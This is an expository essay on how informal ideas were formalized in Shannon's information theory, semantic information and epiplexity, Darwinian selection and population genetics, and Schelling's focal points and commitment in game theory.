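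Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not construct practical ones. Pierce notes that approaching capacity takes complicated encoding and a long delay. Varshney describes two engineers who wanted to send messages of about ten decimal digits over telephone lines and found that the theory was no use for messages that short. The theorem surprised even specialists. Robert Fano of MIT told Guizzo that he couldn't think of anybody who could have guessed that such a theory existed.

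An ingenious engineer could find a good code by trial and error, as Morse did. But to show that no code exceeds capacity, Shannon needed a definition that covered codes nobody had invented yet, just as Turing had needed one that covered every possible method for solving the decision problem.

### What Shannon left out

Shannon deliberately excluded meaning. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because the engineer has to build a system that can carry any message the sender might choose. By his measure, a source of random letters produces more information per letter than a source of English sentences. His formalization leaves out meaning, which is most of what people want from a message.

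The mathematician Warren Weaver, who wrote part of the book version of Shannon's paper, distinguished how accurately symbols are transmitted from what they mean and how they affect the recipient's conduct. He recognized that Shannon's theory dealt only with accuracy, but argued that the theory also mattered for meaning and conduct. Researchers in psychology, biology, economics and linguistics soon borrowed its vocabulary.

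Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, complained that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful elsewhere, but said that applying them was not "a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". Psychologists would have to establish by experiment, for example, whether people sometimes act like ideal decoders. Pierce gives an example of the borrowing Shannon had in mind, in which some researchers tried to calculate how many bits per second the eye and the ear handle. But Shannon's theorems concern how well an engineer can do by choosing a code, and nobody chooses the code that the ear uses.

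Carnap thought that meaning could have a mathematical theory of its own. He and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel set one out in a technical report, *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), and in an article the next year, *Semantic Information* (1953). Where Shannon measured how rare a message is, they measured how much a sentence rules out. The content of a sentence s is

cont(s) = 1 − p(s),

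where p(s) is the probability of s on logical grounds, before any evidence.

Suppose a language can describe only whether it is raining and whether it is cold, and the four possible situations are equally probable. "It is raining" rules out two of the four, so its content is ½. "It is raining and cold" rules out three, so its content is ¾. "It is raining or it is not" rules out none, so its content is 0. "It is raining and it is not raining" rules out all four, so its content is 1, the highest possible.

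Under Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, then, a contradiction carries the most information. They accepted this result. They did not require information to be true, and they said that a contradiction "asserts too much". Later philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Luciano Floridi, avoided the result by counting only true statements as information. But Ferguson, in *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, constructs self-referential statements that these later theories must classify as both conveying and not conveying information, while the original theory handles them consistently. The original result seems to me the smaller problem, because any measure of what a sentence rules out must rank contradictions highest. It does show that ruling things out is only part of the everyday notion of information, since people also want to be able to believe what they are told.

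Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assigns zero information to logical truths, which is at least as awkward. A mathematician can work for years to find out that one statement follows from others, and by this measure the discovery contains no information. Neither their theory nor Shannon's accounts for the work of drawing a conclusion.

### Observers with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to put this right. They were interested in what a machine-learning system can learn from data, and they discuss entropy together with *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. They found three places where these measures seem to conflict with experience:

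1. A fixed procedure cannot add information to data, apart from the few bits it takes to write the procedure down. But the chess program AlphaZero started from the rules alone, played against itself, and ended with megabytes of knowledge about how to play well.
2. The total information in two things is the same whichever comes first. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, and multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.
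3. A model that predicts data as well as possible merely reproduces the process that generated the data. But the author of a murder mystery can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader who predicts the name has to solve the crime.

In each case, the older measures assume that computation is free. With unlimited time, anyone could work out perfect chess from the rules. Finzi and colleagues therefore defined information relative to an observer who can run a program for at most T steps. The observer describes data X in two parts. One part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The other is the data itself, in a code that gives short symbols to whatever P makes probable. Let P* be the program that makes the total length as small as possible, that is, the one that minimizes

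|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the remaining term is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

For a long series of fair coin tosses, the best program only has to make every outcome equally likely, so it is very short. The epiplexity is therefore close to zero, while the entropy is high. For 010101…, both are close to zero. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a fast observer its time-bounded entropy is nearly the length of the whole string, while its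 epiplexity stays nearly constant, so to that observer the computation has created randomness but no structure.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. Roughly, they took a network's prediction error at each step of training, subtracted its final error, and added up the differences. A network that improves a lot over a long time has absorbed a lot of structure from the data.

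In one experiment, a simple rule updated a row of 64 cells 48 times, with each cell's next value depending only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The network had to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, it learned to do this almost at once, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, it made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was zero. With rule 54, it improved slowly and steadily, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run.

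In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The network's remaining uncertainty fell to h bits, the best possible, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with h. For small h, the epiplexity was higher than with nothing hidden, because the network had to learn to infer the missing cells, something the program that generated the data never did.

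They also trained networks on chess games in two formats, with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the format that put the position first had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that format were later much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. They then compared text, chess games and small images, using a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, and over 99 per cent of their information was random detail. Text had the most epiplexity, which may help explain why training on text improves performance on a wide range of other tasks.

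These numbers are less certain than a channel capacity. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity with two methods, one of which typically gave results several times larger than the other, although the two mostly ranked data sets in the same order. They proved that high-epiplexity data exists, but the proof guarantees only an amount that grows with the logarithm of the data's size, far less than they estimate for real text. Epiplexity also does not always rise with computing power. In a further test with rule 54, it fell abruptly once a network had enough computing power to apply the rule step by step, because the network no longer needed to learn shortcuts.

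Finzi and colleagues write that the older measures "come up nearly empty-handed" on their questions. They are questioning the assumption that entropy measures information in every sense of the word, which Shannon himself had rejected by 1956. They don't dispute any of his theorems, and their own definition uses his formula for the length of a code. Shannon had even noticed the difficulty. He pointed out that the digits of π have zero entropy, since a second machine at the receiving end could calculate them, but added that this may be impractical, in which case an engineer can treat the digits as random.

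In computability, independent attempts to define an effective method all arrived at the same functions, whereas definitions of information keep multiplying and disagree about simple cases such as the output of a pseudorandom generator. This is probably because "information" refers to several concepts. An engineer who rents out a cable, a logician who compares two sentences and a researcher who chooses training data want to measure different things. Carnap similarly found that "confirms" refers to two different relations. AlphaZero is a hard case for using entropy to measure learning, but it poses no problem for the engineer's use of entropy.

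Epiplexity formalizes part of what Shannon left out, but not meaning or truth. A network could learn a great deal of structure from a large, well-organized collection of false reports.

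## Natural selection before and after population genetics

Turing and Shannon needed exact definitions because they wanted to prove that certain things were impossible. Darwin wanted to explain why living things suit their surroundings so well and how one species can give rise to others. He could do most of this with four premises in plain English:

1. Variation. The members of a species differ from one another.
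2. Inheritance. Offspring tend to resemble their parents, including in the ways their parents differed from the rest.
3. Struggle. Every species produces more young than can survive. Even elephants, which breed slowly, would overrun the earth if hunger, disease and predators did not limit their numbers.
4. Differential survival. Some of the differences affect which individuals survive and reproduce.

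Useful traits tend to become more common. Wolves with longer legs, for example, catch more prey and leave more young, which inherit the long legs. Darwin argued that many rounds of this process could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye, and one species into several. He could also explain some cases in which nothing changes. Primroses have two forms of flower, and he thought neither form replaces the other because having both encourages plants to cross with one another, which benefits them.

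Darwin didn't know how inheritance works, but Radick (2023) argues in *Myth 18* that he didn't need to. Breeders and doctors took it for granted that offspring inherit their parents' peculiarities, and Darwin's argument for natural selection requires no other assumption about inheritance.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out, showing that something can be explained is different from explaining it. Darwin's premises don't imply how large an advantage has to be to spread, or how many generations that takes. In the 1872 edition of the *Origin*, Darwin regretted that nobody could determine how many years it takes to modify a species. The gap was serious because physicists then believed that the earth was not much more than 100 million years old.

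### Jenkin's objection

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published *The Origin of Species*, an anonymous review of Darwin's book. He argued that natural selection could do much less than Darwin claimed. He granted that it could improve ordinary traits, such as the length of a hare's legs, because many hares in every generation have longer legs than average. But he thought new organs would have to start with rare individuals, which breeders called "sports".

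Suppose that only ten thousand out of a million animals survive to breed. An ordinary animal's chance of survival is one in a hundred, so a sport with twice that chance still has only one in fifty. If it does breed, its mate will almost certainly be ordinary, and Jenkin expected their offspring to be "intermediate" between the two. He expected each later generation to be closer to the average, so that after a few generations the advantage would be too small to matter. Jenkin, who took white superiority for granted, gave the example of a white sailor shipwrecked on an island of Black people. He wrote that the sailor might become king and have many children, but the islanders would never turn white.

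Jenkin also considered what would happen if every descendant inherited the advantage undiluted. He said the descendants would soon replace the old species, although calculating how many generations this would take would be "a stiff mathematical problem". He set this case aside because he thought it amounted to the creation of a new species and was no longer Darwin's theory.

Many later writers have said that Jenkin exposed a fatal flaw in Darwin's theory that only Mendel's genetics could repair. Thierry Hoquet calls this a myth in *Darwin and the White Shipwrecked Sailor* (2024), arguing that scholars read blending inheritance into the review long afterwards and that Darwin was probably mostly unimpressed by it. The claim about Darwin is hard to accept, because Morris (1994) reports that he considered the review the most valuable critique of the *Origin* he had ever read, and Pikaia's *Darwin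 e Jenkin una storia ancora in corso* (2026) quotes him as saying that Jenkin gave him a lot of trouble but was more useful than any other reviewer. "Blending" may be a later label, but Jenkin did assume that the offspring of a sport are intermediate.

But the review did not stop Darwinism either. As Radick explains, Darwin had never relied much on sports, and he dropped them from the next edition. He thought evolution worked mainly through small differences that many individuals share. Breeders preserve such differences by mating the best with the best, and Darwin believed the struggle for existence has a similar effect because it kills most of the others. Radick traces the review's later fame to the English mathematician Ronald Fisher, whose 1930 book described blending as a weakness of Darwin's theory.

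### What blending does to variation

Fisher's argument applies to ordinary differences as well as to sports (rare, large variations). Suppose that every child's height is midway between its parents' heights, and that people choose their mates without regard to height. The average of two independent values has half the variance of a single value, so the variance in height halves each generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. Natural selection then has almost no variation to act on, unless new variation keeps appearing.

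A. S. Davis had worked on this problem in 1871, in what Rogers (2018), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, calls the first coherent quantitative model of evolution. Nobody noticed it for over a century. Under blending, a sport's advantage doesn't quite disappear, but ends up spread thinly over the whole population. If the sport's chance of surviving is 1 + s times the normal chance, in a population of N, the average chance eventually rises by a proportion of about

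2s²/N.

Davis derived this for s = 1, a sport with twice the normal chance. In a population of 10,000, one such sport raises the average by 0.02 per cent, so it would take about 3,500 of them, one after another, to double the average. Jenkin was right that a single sport would change very little, but he had not shown that a long series of them would also change very little.

Gregor Mendel had already found, in his experiments with peas, that inheritance doesn't work by blending. An individual has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them, chosen at random and normally unchanged. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. If individuals mate at random, the next generation consists of

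- AA, with frequency p²
- Aa, with frequency 2pq
- aa, with frequency q².

All the genes that the aa individuals pass on are a, and so are half the genes from the Aa individuals. The frequency of a is therefore q² + pq = q(q + p) = q, the same as before. *J. B. S. Haldane, Ernst Mayr and the Beanbag Genetics Dispute* (Rao and Nanjundiah, 2010) describes this as a conservation law. Without selection, mutation or migration, a large population keeps its variation. In a population of N, chance removes only about 1 part in 2N of the variation per generation, whereas blending would remove half.

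Darwin himself had seen a trait vanish for a generation and come back undiluted. In the 1860s he crossed normal snapdragons with a variety that had abnormally shaped flowers. All the offspring looked normal, but the next generation had 88 normal plants and 37 abnormal ones, which is not far from Mendel's ratio of three to one. According to Radick, Darwin regarded this as one of many possible patterns of inheritance, and he probably wouldn't have changed his mind if he had read Mendel's paper.

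Rogers calculated how much difference the mechanism makes. Suppose that 2Nu useful mutations arise in each generation, where u is the mutation rate per gene copy. Under blending, each raises average fitness by a proportion of 2s²/N, so together they raise it by

2Nu × 2s²/N = 4us².

Under Mendelian inheritance, chance eliminates most new mutations while they are rare, but a fraction 2s of them spread to the whole population. Each of those raises average fitness by 2s, because everyone then has two copies. The total is

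2Nu × 2s × 2s = 8Nus²,

which is 2N times as large. In a population of 10,000, adaptation would be 20,000 times slower under blending. The Victorians also underestimated the age of the earth, but only by a factor of 10 to 100.

The comparison assumes the same supply of useful mutations in both cases. Fisher thought Darwin had made up for blending by supposing that changes in the environment constantly produce new variation. With 20,000 times as many mutations, natural selection would work just as fast under blending. So the calculation shows how much extra variation Darwin would have needed, which nobody could have estimated from the four premises. It does not prove that natural selection fails under blending.

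### Haldane's equation

In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane, who founded population genetics with Fisher and the American Sewall Wright, began to solve Jenkin's stiff problem. Haldane, in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*, an essay published forty years later, restated one of his first results. Suppose the version a is recessive, so that it affects only individuals with two copies, and that selection kills a fraction k of those individuals. The survivors make up 1 − kq² of the original population, and the frequency of a among them is

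q' = (q − kq²)/(1 − kq²).

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this gives

q' = (0.5 − 0.025)/(1 − 0.025) ≈ 0.487.

So the frequency drops by about 0.013 in one generation. With q = 0.01 it gives

q' = (0.01 − 0.00001)/(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.00999,

a drop of about 0.00001. Selection against each aa individual is equally strong in both cases, but the frequency takes about 30 generations to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and about 1,000 to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. When a is that rare, only one individual in 10,000 has two copies. The other 99 per cent of the copies are in Aa individuals, where selection can't affect them.

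To derive his equation, Haldane had to assume an infinite population, non-overlapping generations, random mating, no mutation and constant selection. Even then, the equation has no simple general solution. He wrote that the mathematics might impress zoologists but did not greatly impress mathematicians.

Haldane also applied his methods to the peppered moth. In the nineteenth century a dark form had spread through England's industrial districts, where soot blackened the surfaces on which the moths rest. Cook and Turner (2020), in *Fifty per cent and all that*, explain that Haldane took the dark form to be about 1 per cent of the Manchester population in 1848 and 99 per cent fifty generations later. He concluded that dark moths must have left about 50 per cent more offspring than pale ones. According to Haldane, few or no biologists believed this, because those who thought about numbers at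 all were used to advantages of 1 per cent or less. They began to take it seriously only in the 1950s, after Bernard Kettlewell's field experiments, which found evidence in one blackened wood that dark moths were at least twice as fit as pale ones.

Haldane's figure was probably too high. Cook and Turner consider 15 to 30 per cent more plausible. The pale form is recessive, so the last pale genes are hidden in dark moths and disappear slowly. This makes the estimate depend heavily on the final percentage. If dark moths had reached 95 per cent rather than 99, Haldane's method would give an advantage of about 25 per cent. Kettlewell's experiments don't confirm the exact figure, since he measured how many moths birds ate, not how many offspring the moths left. But even 15 per cent is far more than biologists had thought likely, and decades before anyone observed such strong selection, Haldane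 had inferred it from two rough percentages and a date.

### Mayr's question

In 1959, a hundred years after the *Origin*, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked what precisely Fisher, Wright and Haldane had contributed to the theory of evolution. He complained that they treated evolution as adding beans to a bag and taking others out. But genes interact, so the same gene can be useful in one combination and harmful in another. The theory also explained little about the origin of new species, which was Mayr's main interest.

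Wright answered that he had studied interactions between genes all along, and that following one gene at a time does not mean ignoring the others. Rao and Nanjundiah report that Mayr later admitted he had not read the three men's work carefully before attacking it.

Haldane replied with examples of verbal arguments that sound convincing but are wrong. One was that mutation limits the speed of evolution because it is by far the slowest process involved, with a given gene rarely mutating more than once per 100,000 copies in each generation. But a species with 500,000 members has a million copies of each gene. At that rate, the gene mutates ten times per generation, so a lack of mutations does not delay selection.

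Ewens (2008), in *On Haldane's 'defense of beanbag genetics'*, was not persuaded, because few mutations are useful and chance eliminates most of those that are. In Rogers's formula, 8Nus², doubling the mutation rate, u, doubles the rate of adaptation. Ewens adds that under the geneticist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which concerns mutations that make no difference to survival, the rate of evolution equals the mutation rate. (A population of N produces 2Nu such mutations per generation, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing all the other versions of the gene, so the rate is u.) Mathematicians can therefore still disagree about what sets the pace of evolution, but they have to state which mutations they mean and how large the population is.

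Haldane's second example was his own argument that, in the long run, mutation must create copies of a harmful gene as fast as selection removes them. A doctor who knows how many people die of haemophilia can therefore estimate how often the gene mutates, and Haldane used this method to make the first estimate of a human mutation rate. But he later calculated that, for most recessive genes, a population may need several thousand generations (more than 50,000 years for humans) to get even halfway to this balance. He complained that other people used his method where it gave false results, because few had read the later papers and fewer had understood them. Ewens thinks Haldane's own estimates were also doubtful, because the human population was changing and Haldane did not calculate the margin of error.

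Haldane compared mathematics to scaffolding within which biologists can build a reasonably secure theory in words. But he thought it could also mislead them. Fisher had shown that if Aa individuals are fitter than both AA and aa, the population keeps both versions of the gene. Biologists then tended to assume this explanation whenever they found two versions of a gene persisting. Haldane and a colleague later proved that selection whose direction fluctuates can sometimes preserve both versions too. He suspected that if he had published this first, biologists might have assumed it was the usual explanation, although he believed it was the rarer one.

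### The cost of selection

In the same essay, Haldane defended a 1957 argument of his that failed. He had argued that natural selection has a "cost", because a better gene can replace a worse one only if enough individuals with the worse one die or fail to breed. If selection acted on many genes at once, the population might not be able to sustain the losses.

Suppose 1,000 genes each multiply fitness independently, and the better version of each raises it by 1 per cent. An individual with all the better versions would leave 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as many offspring as one with none of them. No mammal could do that, so selection seems unable to act on so many genes at once.

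Mayr questioned this in a letter to Haldane in January 1961. An individual with several bad genes may die where an individual with only one would survive, so a single death can remove several bad genes. Mayr asked whether this would change the calculation, and Rao and Nanjundiah say that it does. Haldane's algebra was correct, but it assumed that selection acts on each gene independently. Later theorists showed that the cost can be negligible if, for example, selection removes the individuals with the most bad genes. Ewens notes that Haldane's argument also contradicts his own work on the moth. Haldane had calculated that a species cannot cope if its fittest members need an advantage of more than 10 per cent, but the dark moths had several times that.

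Mayr, arguing verbally, rightly questioned an assumption in Haldane's equations, but others needed mathematics to show how much it mattered. In the meantime, Kimura had accepted Haldane's estimate of the cost of selection and inferred from it that most mutations must be neutral. The neutral theory, one of the most productive in the field, therefore started from a mistaken calculation.

Ewens thinks Haldane defended the wrong things. He grants that the broad outline of evolutionary theory doesn't require mathematics, because Darwin produced it without any. In his view, Haldane should have started with the discovery that Mendelian inheritance preserves variation, which showed that Darwin's theory is both compatible with Mendel's and dependent on it. Even Mayr allowed that the mathematicians had made one contribution, which was to show what Darwin could not, that natural selection could have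 produced evolution in the time available.

Rao and Nanjundiah report that the geneticist James Crow also thought Haldane had claimed too little. Haldane could have mentioned other successes. Researchers disagreed about how people inherit the ABO blood groups until 1924, when Felix Bernstein settled the question by analysing how common each group is in whole populations. Mathematicians also tested one of Mayr's own ideas, that new species often begin when a few individuals become isolated and chance reshuffles their genes into a new, well-matched combination. In 1984 Nick Barton and Brian Charlesworth analysed this process in detail and found that a favourable new combination is unlikely to arise in such a small group. Most theorists now think Mayr was mistaken about this, though he was right that species usually split when a geographical barrier divides them.

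### Fitness

In everyday English, a fit animal is one that is strong, healthy or well suited to its life. In population genetics, fitness is expected reproductive success, expressed as a number. In Haldane's equation, the fitness of aa individuals is 1 − k times that of the others. Geneticists can use the equation without knowing where the number comes from. In an example based on one of Haldane's, one type of plant produces 10 per cent more seeds than another, but its seeds are only 95 per cent as likely to germinate. Its relative fitness is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, whatever the reason for either difference.

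The formal concept of fitness also has hard cases. Two types may leave the same number of offspring on average, but if one breeds at half the age of the other, it will take over a growing population. Biologists who define fitness as the expected number of offspring therefore have to specify the period over which they count.

In 1970 the American George Price found an equation that holds for any population and any measurable trait:

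W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the trait value of individual i, wᵢ is its number of offspring, and Δzᵢ is the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. W is the average number of offspring, ΔZ is the change in the population's average trait value, and E is an average over all the parents. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

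Suppose one self-fertilizing plant is 1 metre tall and leaves one offspring, and another is 3 metres tall and leaves three. If all the offspring are as tall as their parents, the average height rises from 2 metres to 2.5. The covariance is 1, the last term is 0, and W is 2, so the equation also gives a ΔZ of 0.5. If the tall plant's offspring grow to only 2 metres, the last term is −1.5 and the average falls to 1.75 metres, even though the taller plant had more offspring. "Offspring resemble their parents" is too loose to distinguish these two cases, but the equation distinguishes them by the value of its last term.

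But the equation follows from the definitions by algebra alone, so it can't predict anything by itself; someone first has to count the offspring. Haldane's equation does predict many generations ahead if k stays the same, but it doesn't explain why k has its value.

The two approaches can also give different answers about whether selection is taking place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that Aa individuals are the fittest and the population has settled at a stable mixture of A and a. In an equation like Haldane's, the fitness differences remain, so selection continues. In Price's equation, the covariance between carrying A and leaving offspring is zero, so selection has stopped. Darwin's phrase "natural selection" covered both the cause and its effect on the population, and biologists now have a separate formal concept for each.

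Neither equation allows anyone to calculate fitness from an organism's traits. On the Wirral, near Liverpool, dark peppered moths fell from 94.2 per cent of the population in 1959 to 2.7 per cent in 2002, as the air became cleaner. Cook and Turner put the dark moths' disadvantage during such declines at 20 to 30 per cent. Equally dark moths had come to dominate the population in Manchester a century earlier. A biologist would have had to know about the soot, the trees and the birds to work out whether dark wings were an advantage or a disadvantage, let alone how large it was.

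## Focal points and commitment in game theory

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued, mostly in prose, that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, and that people who can't communicate can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Within fifteen years, game theorists had an exact definition that captured much of the first idea. They also have formal theories of the second, but these can't be used to make predictions until someone determines what stands out to the players.

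### Gaining by giving up options

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer offers "$16,000, cross my heart" for a house, the seller can only accept or refuse. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house will accept, so whoever commits first has the advantage. If only some people treat the words this way, they have an advantage over everyone else, whose "final" offers don't bind them. If the two sides bargain by post, both may sign binding letters at incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

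Union leaders can do something similar by convincing their members that any wage below $2 is a betrayal. They can then no longer settle for $1.60 even if they want to, and management knows it. Schelling also noted that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it.

### Empty threats

To see what mathematics added, suppose a firm is thinking of entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The incumbent threatens a price war. The payoffs are:

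| What happens | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent shares the market | 3 | 4 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent starts a price war | −2 | 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant comes in and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent plans a price war and the entrant stays out. The entrant would lose 2 by coming in, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a price war that it never has to fight.

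The second equilibrium depends on a bluff, because once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 1 from a price war and 4 from sharing. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why game theorists tended to miss such problems. Following John von Neumann, they reduced games to a single step in which everyone chooses a complete plan at once, which hides the order of moves.

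In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the players' plans are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. The plan for a price war fails this test, so only the equilibrium with entry remains. In 1975 Selten refined the idea by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. If the entrant comes in by mistake one time in a hundred, planning a price war lowers the incumbent's average payoff by 0.03, whereas without mistakes the plan made no difference to it.

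The incumbent can gain by making one of its own outcomes worse. Before the entrant decides, it can sign a contract to pay an outsider 5 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would then give it 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than a price war, so its threat to start one is credible. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent gets 10 instead of 4 without paying the outsider.

Schelling had noticed that contracts like this can be renegotiated. If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent can offer the outsider 1 to tear up the contract. The outsider gets 1 instead of nothing, and the incumbent gets 3 instead of 1. An entrant who foresees this will come in. The contract works only if the outsider is unreachable or has a reputation for never renegotiating. Subgame perfection gives the right answer both for the game with renegotiation and for the game without it, but people still have to judge which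 game they are in.

Schelling's prose helped lead to this mathematics. According to Myerson, Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about commitment that the usual approach assumed away. Richard Zeckhauser (1989) credits Schelling with precise concepts of threats, promises and commitments long before perfect equilibrium became a standard tool. The Nobel Prize committee (2005) wrote that others took a long time to develop his ideas fully, partly because of "the steepness of the subsequent steps".

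### Reputation

Schelling observed that people often make threats credible by staking their reputation on them. Formal theory showed that this is harder to justify than it seems. Suppose an incumbent firm faces a possible entrant in each of twenty towns, one after another. Intuitively, it should fight the first few with price wars to scare off the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare, so it will share the market. The last entrant knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter it, and the incumbent will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because he found the argument valid but didn't think a sensible firm would follow it.

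In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that the paradox disappears if entrants think there is even a small chance that the incumbent enjoys price wars. An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight early, so that entrants remain unsure whether it enjoys them. With the payoffs above, an entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 60 per cent.

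Myerson describes another way reputation can work. Two people meet twice. At the first meeting, each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, but someone who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets 50 and leaves the partner with 0. If the second meeting has the same payoffs, a promise to be friendly then isn't credible, because aggression gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But if mutual friendliness at the second meeting gives each person 50, mutual aggression still gives each 20, and aggression towards a friendly partner gives only 40, then mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria of that meeting. Each person can therefore credibly promise to be friendly at the second meeting if the other is friendly at the first, and threaten to be aggressive otherwise. Someone who is aggressive at the first meeting then gains 20 there but loses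 30 at the second.

This solution works only because the second meeting has two equilibria. The payoffs don't determine which one people will expect, or which acts they will regard as a breach. Myerson's example is Athens' decision to destroy Melos in the Peloponnesian War. The Melians, who were Dorians, hoped Athens could spare them and still be known for subduing every island that Ionians had settled. The Athenians thought the other islands expected them to subdue *every* island in the Aegean, and would revolt if they made an exception. Either reputation could have held the empire together. Subgame perfection can rule out empty threats, but it doesn't explain how people come to understand a threat in the same way.

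### Where to meet

Suppose two friends must each travel to either Paris or Dijon and can't communicate. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: both go to Paris, both go to Dijon, or each tosses a fair coin, in which case they meet half the time.

Swapping the names of the cities doesn't change the payoffs, so a rule based only on payoffs can't single out either city. The only equilibrium that gives both cities the same probability is the coin toss, which is the worst of the three. Most people would presumably choose Paris.

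Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*, an option on which people's expectations converge because each expects the other to expect it. Not every equilibrium is a focal point, since meeting in Dijon is an equilibrium too. A focal point also need not be the option that most people like or notice first. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists with identical maps had to find each other. Most people chose the crossroads when the map had one crossroads and many houses, and the house when it had one house and many crossroads. Even if houses are more prominent than crossroads, that doesn't help the parachutists choose the same house when there are several.

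He tried his puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents:

- Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails.
- Asked to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 out of 41 ticked the top left.
- Asked to split $100 into two piles in the same way as a partner, 36 out of 41 split it evenly.
- Asked where and when to meet in New York, most went to the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. (Schelling thought the choice of station might reflect the fact that he had asked people in New Haven.)

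Two random people from the second group would have ticked the same square at least 34 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance.

Details that don't affect the payoffs could change people's answers. Schelling posed a problem in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree on how to share a $25 tax without talking. Of the 16 people he asked, 12 proposed that the poorer person pay $10 and the richer $15. Mathematically, this is the same problem as dividing a sum of money between two people, and almost everyone divided that sum equally. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally too.

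### Controlled experiments

Schelling's surveys show that people coordinate, but not whether they are trying to predict each other's choices or just choosing what they like. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) developed a method for distinguishing the two. One group just picks an option. A second group is rewarded for guessing what someone picked, and a third for matching a partner who is also trying to match them. An option has *primary salience* if people tend to pick it, and *secondary salience* if they tend to expect others to pick it.

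Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues used this method in 2010. They asked Dutch participants to choose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. 17 per cent chose Mannheim when guessing what someone else had picked, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match a partner. Mannheim was focal, though not popular, because it is the only city on the list that isn't a capital.

People trying to coordinate don't always choose the odd one out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same item as a partner. When the options were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin. When they were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose Shanghai, and students matched no more often than chance. Yet when other students were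 asked which item didn't belong, 92 per cent chose Shanghai. The famous presidents seem to have distracted people from a solution they could easily have found.

Small conflicts of interest cause more trouble. Schelling thought that people would accept an unfavourable focal point rather than fail to coordinate, because "beggars cannot be choosers" about the signal. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this by asking pairs of people to choose X or Y, paying them only if their choices matched. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a later survey by Crawford, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Nagore Iriberri, gives the results. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

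| Payoffs if both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, people coordinated less often than if they had tossed coins. Most chose the option that was better for their partner, out of something like politeness, so their choices didn't match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that was better for themselves, and again their choices didn't match.

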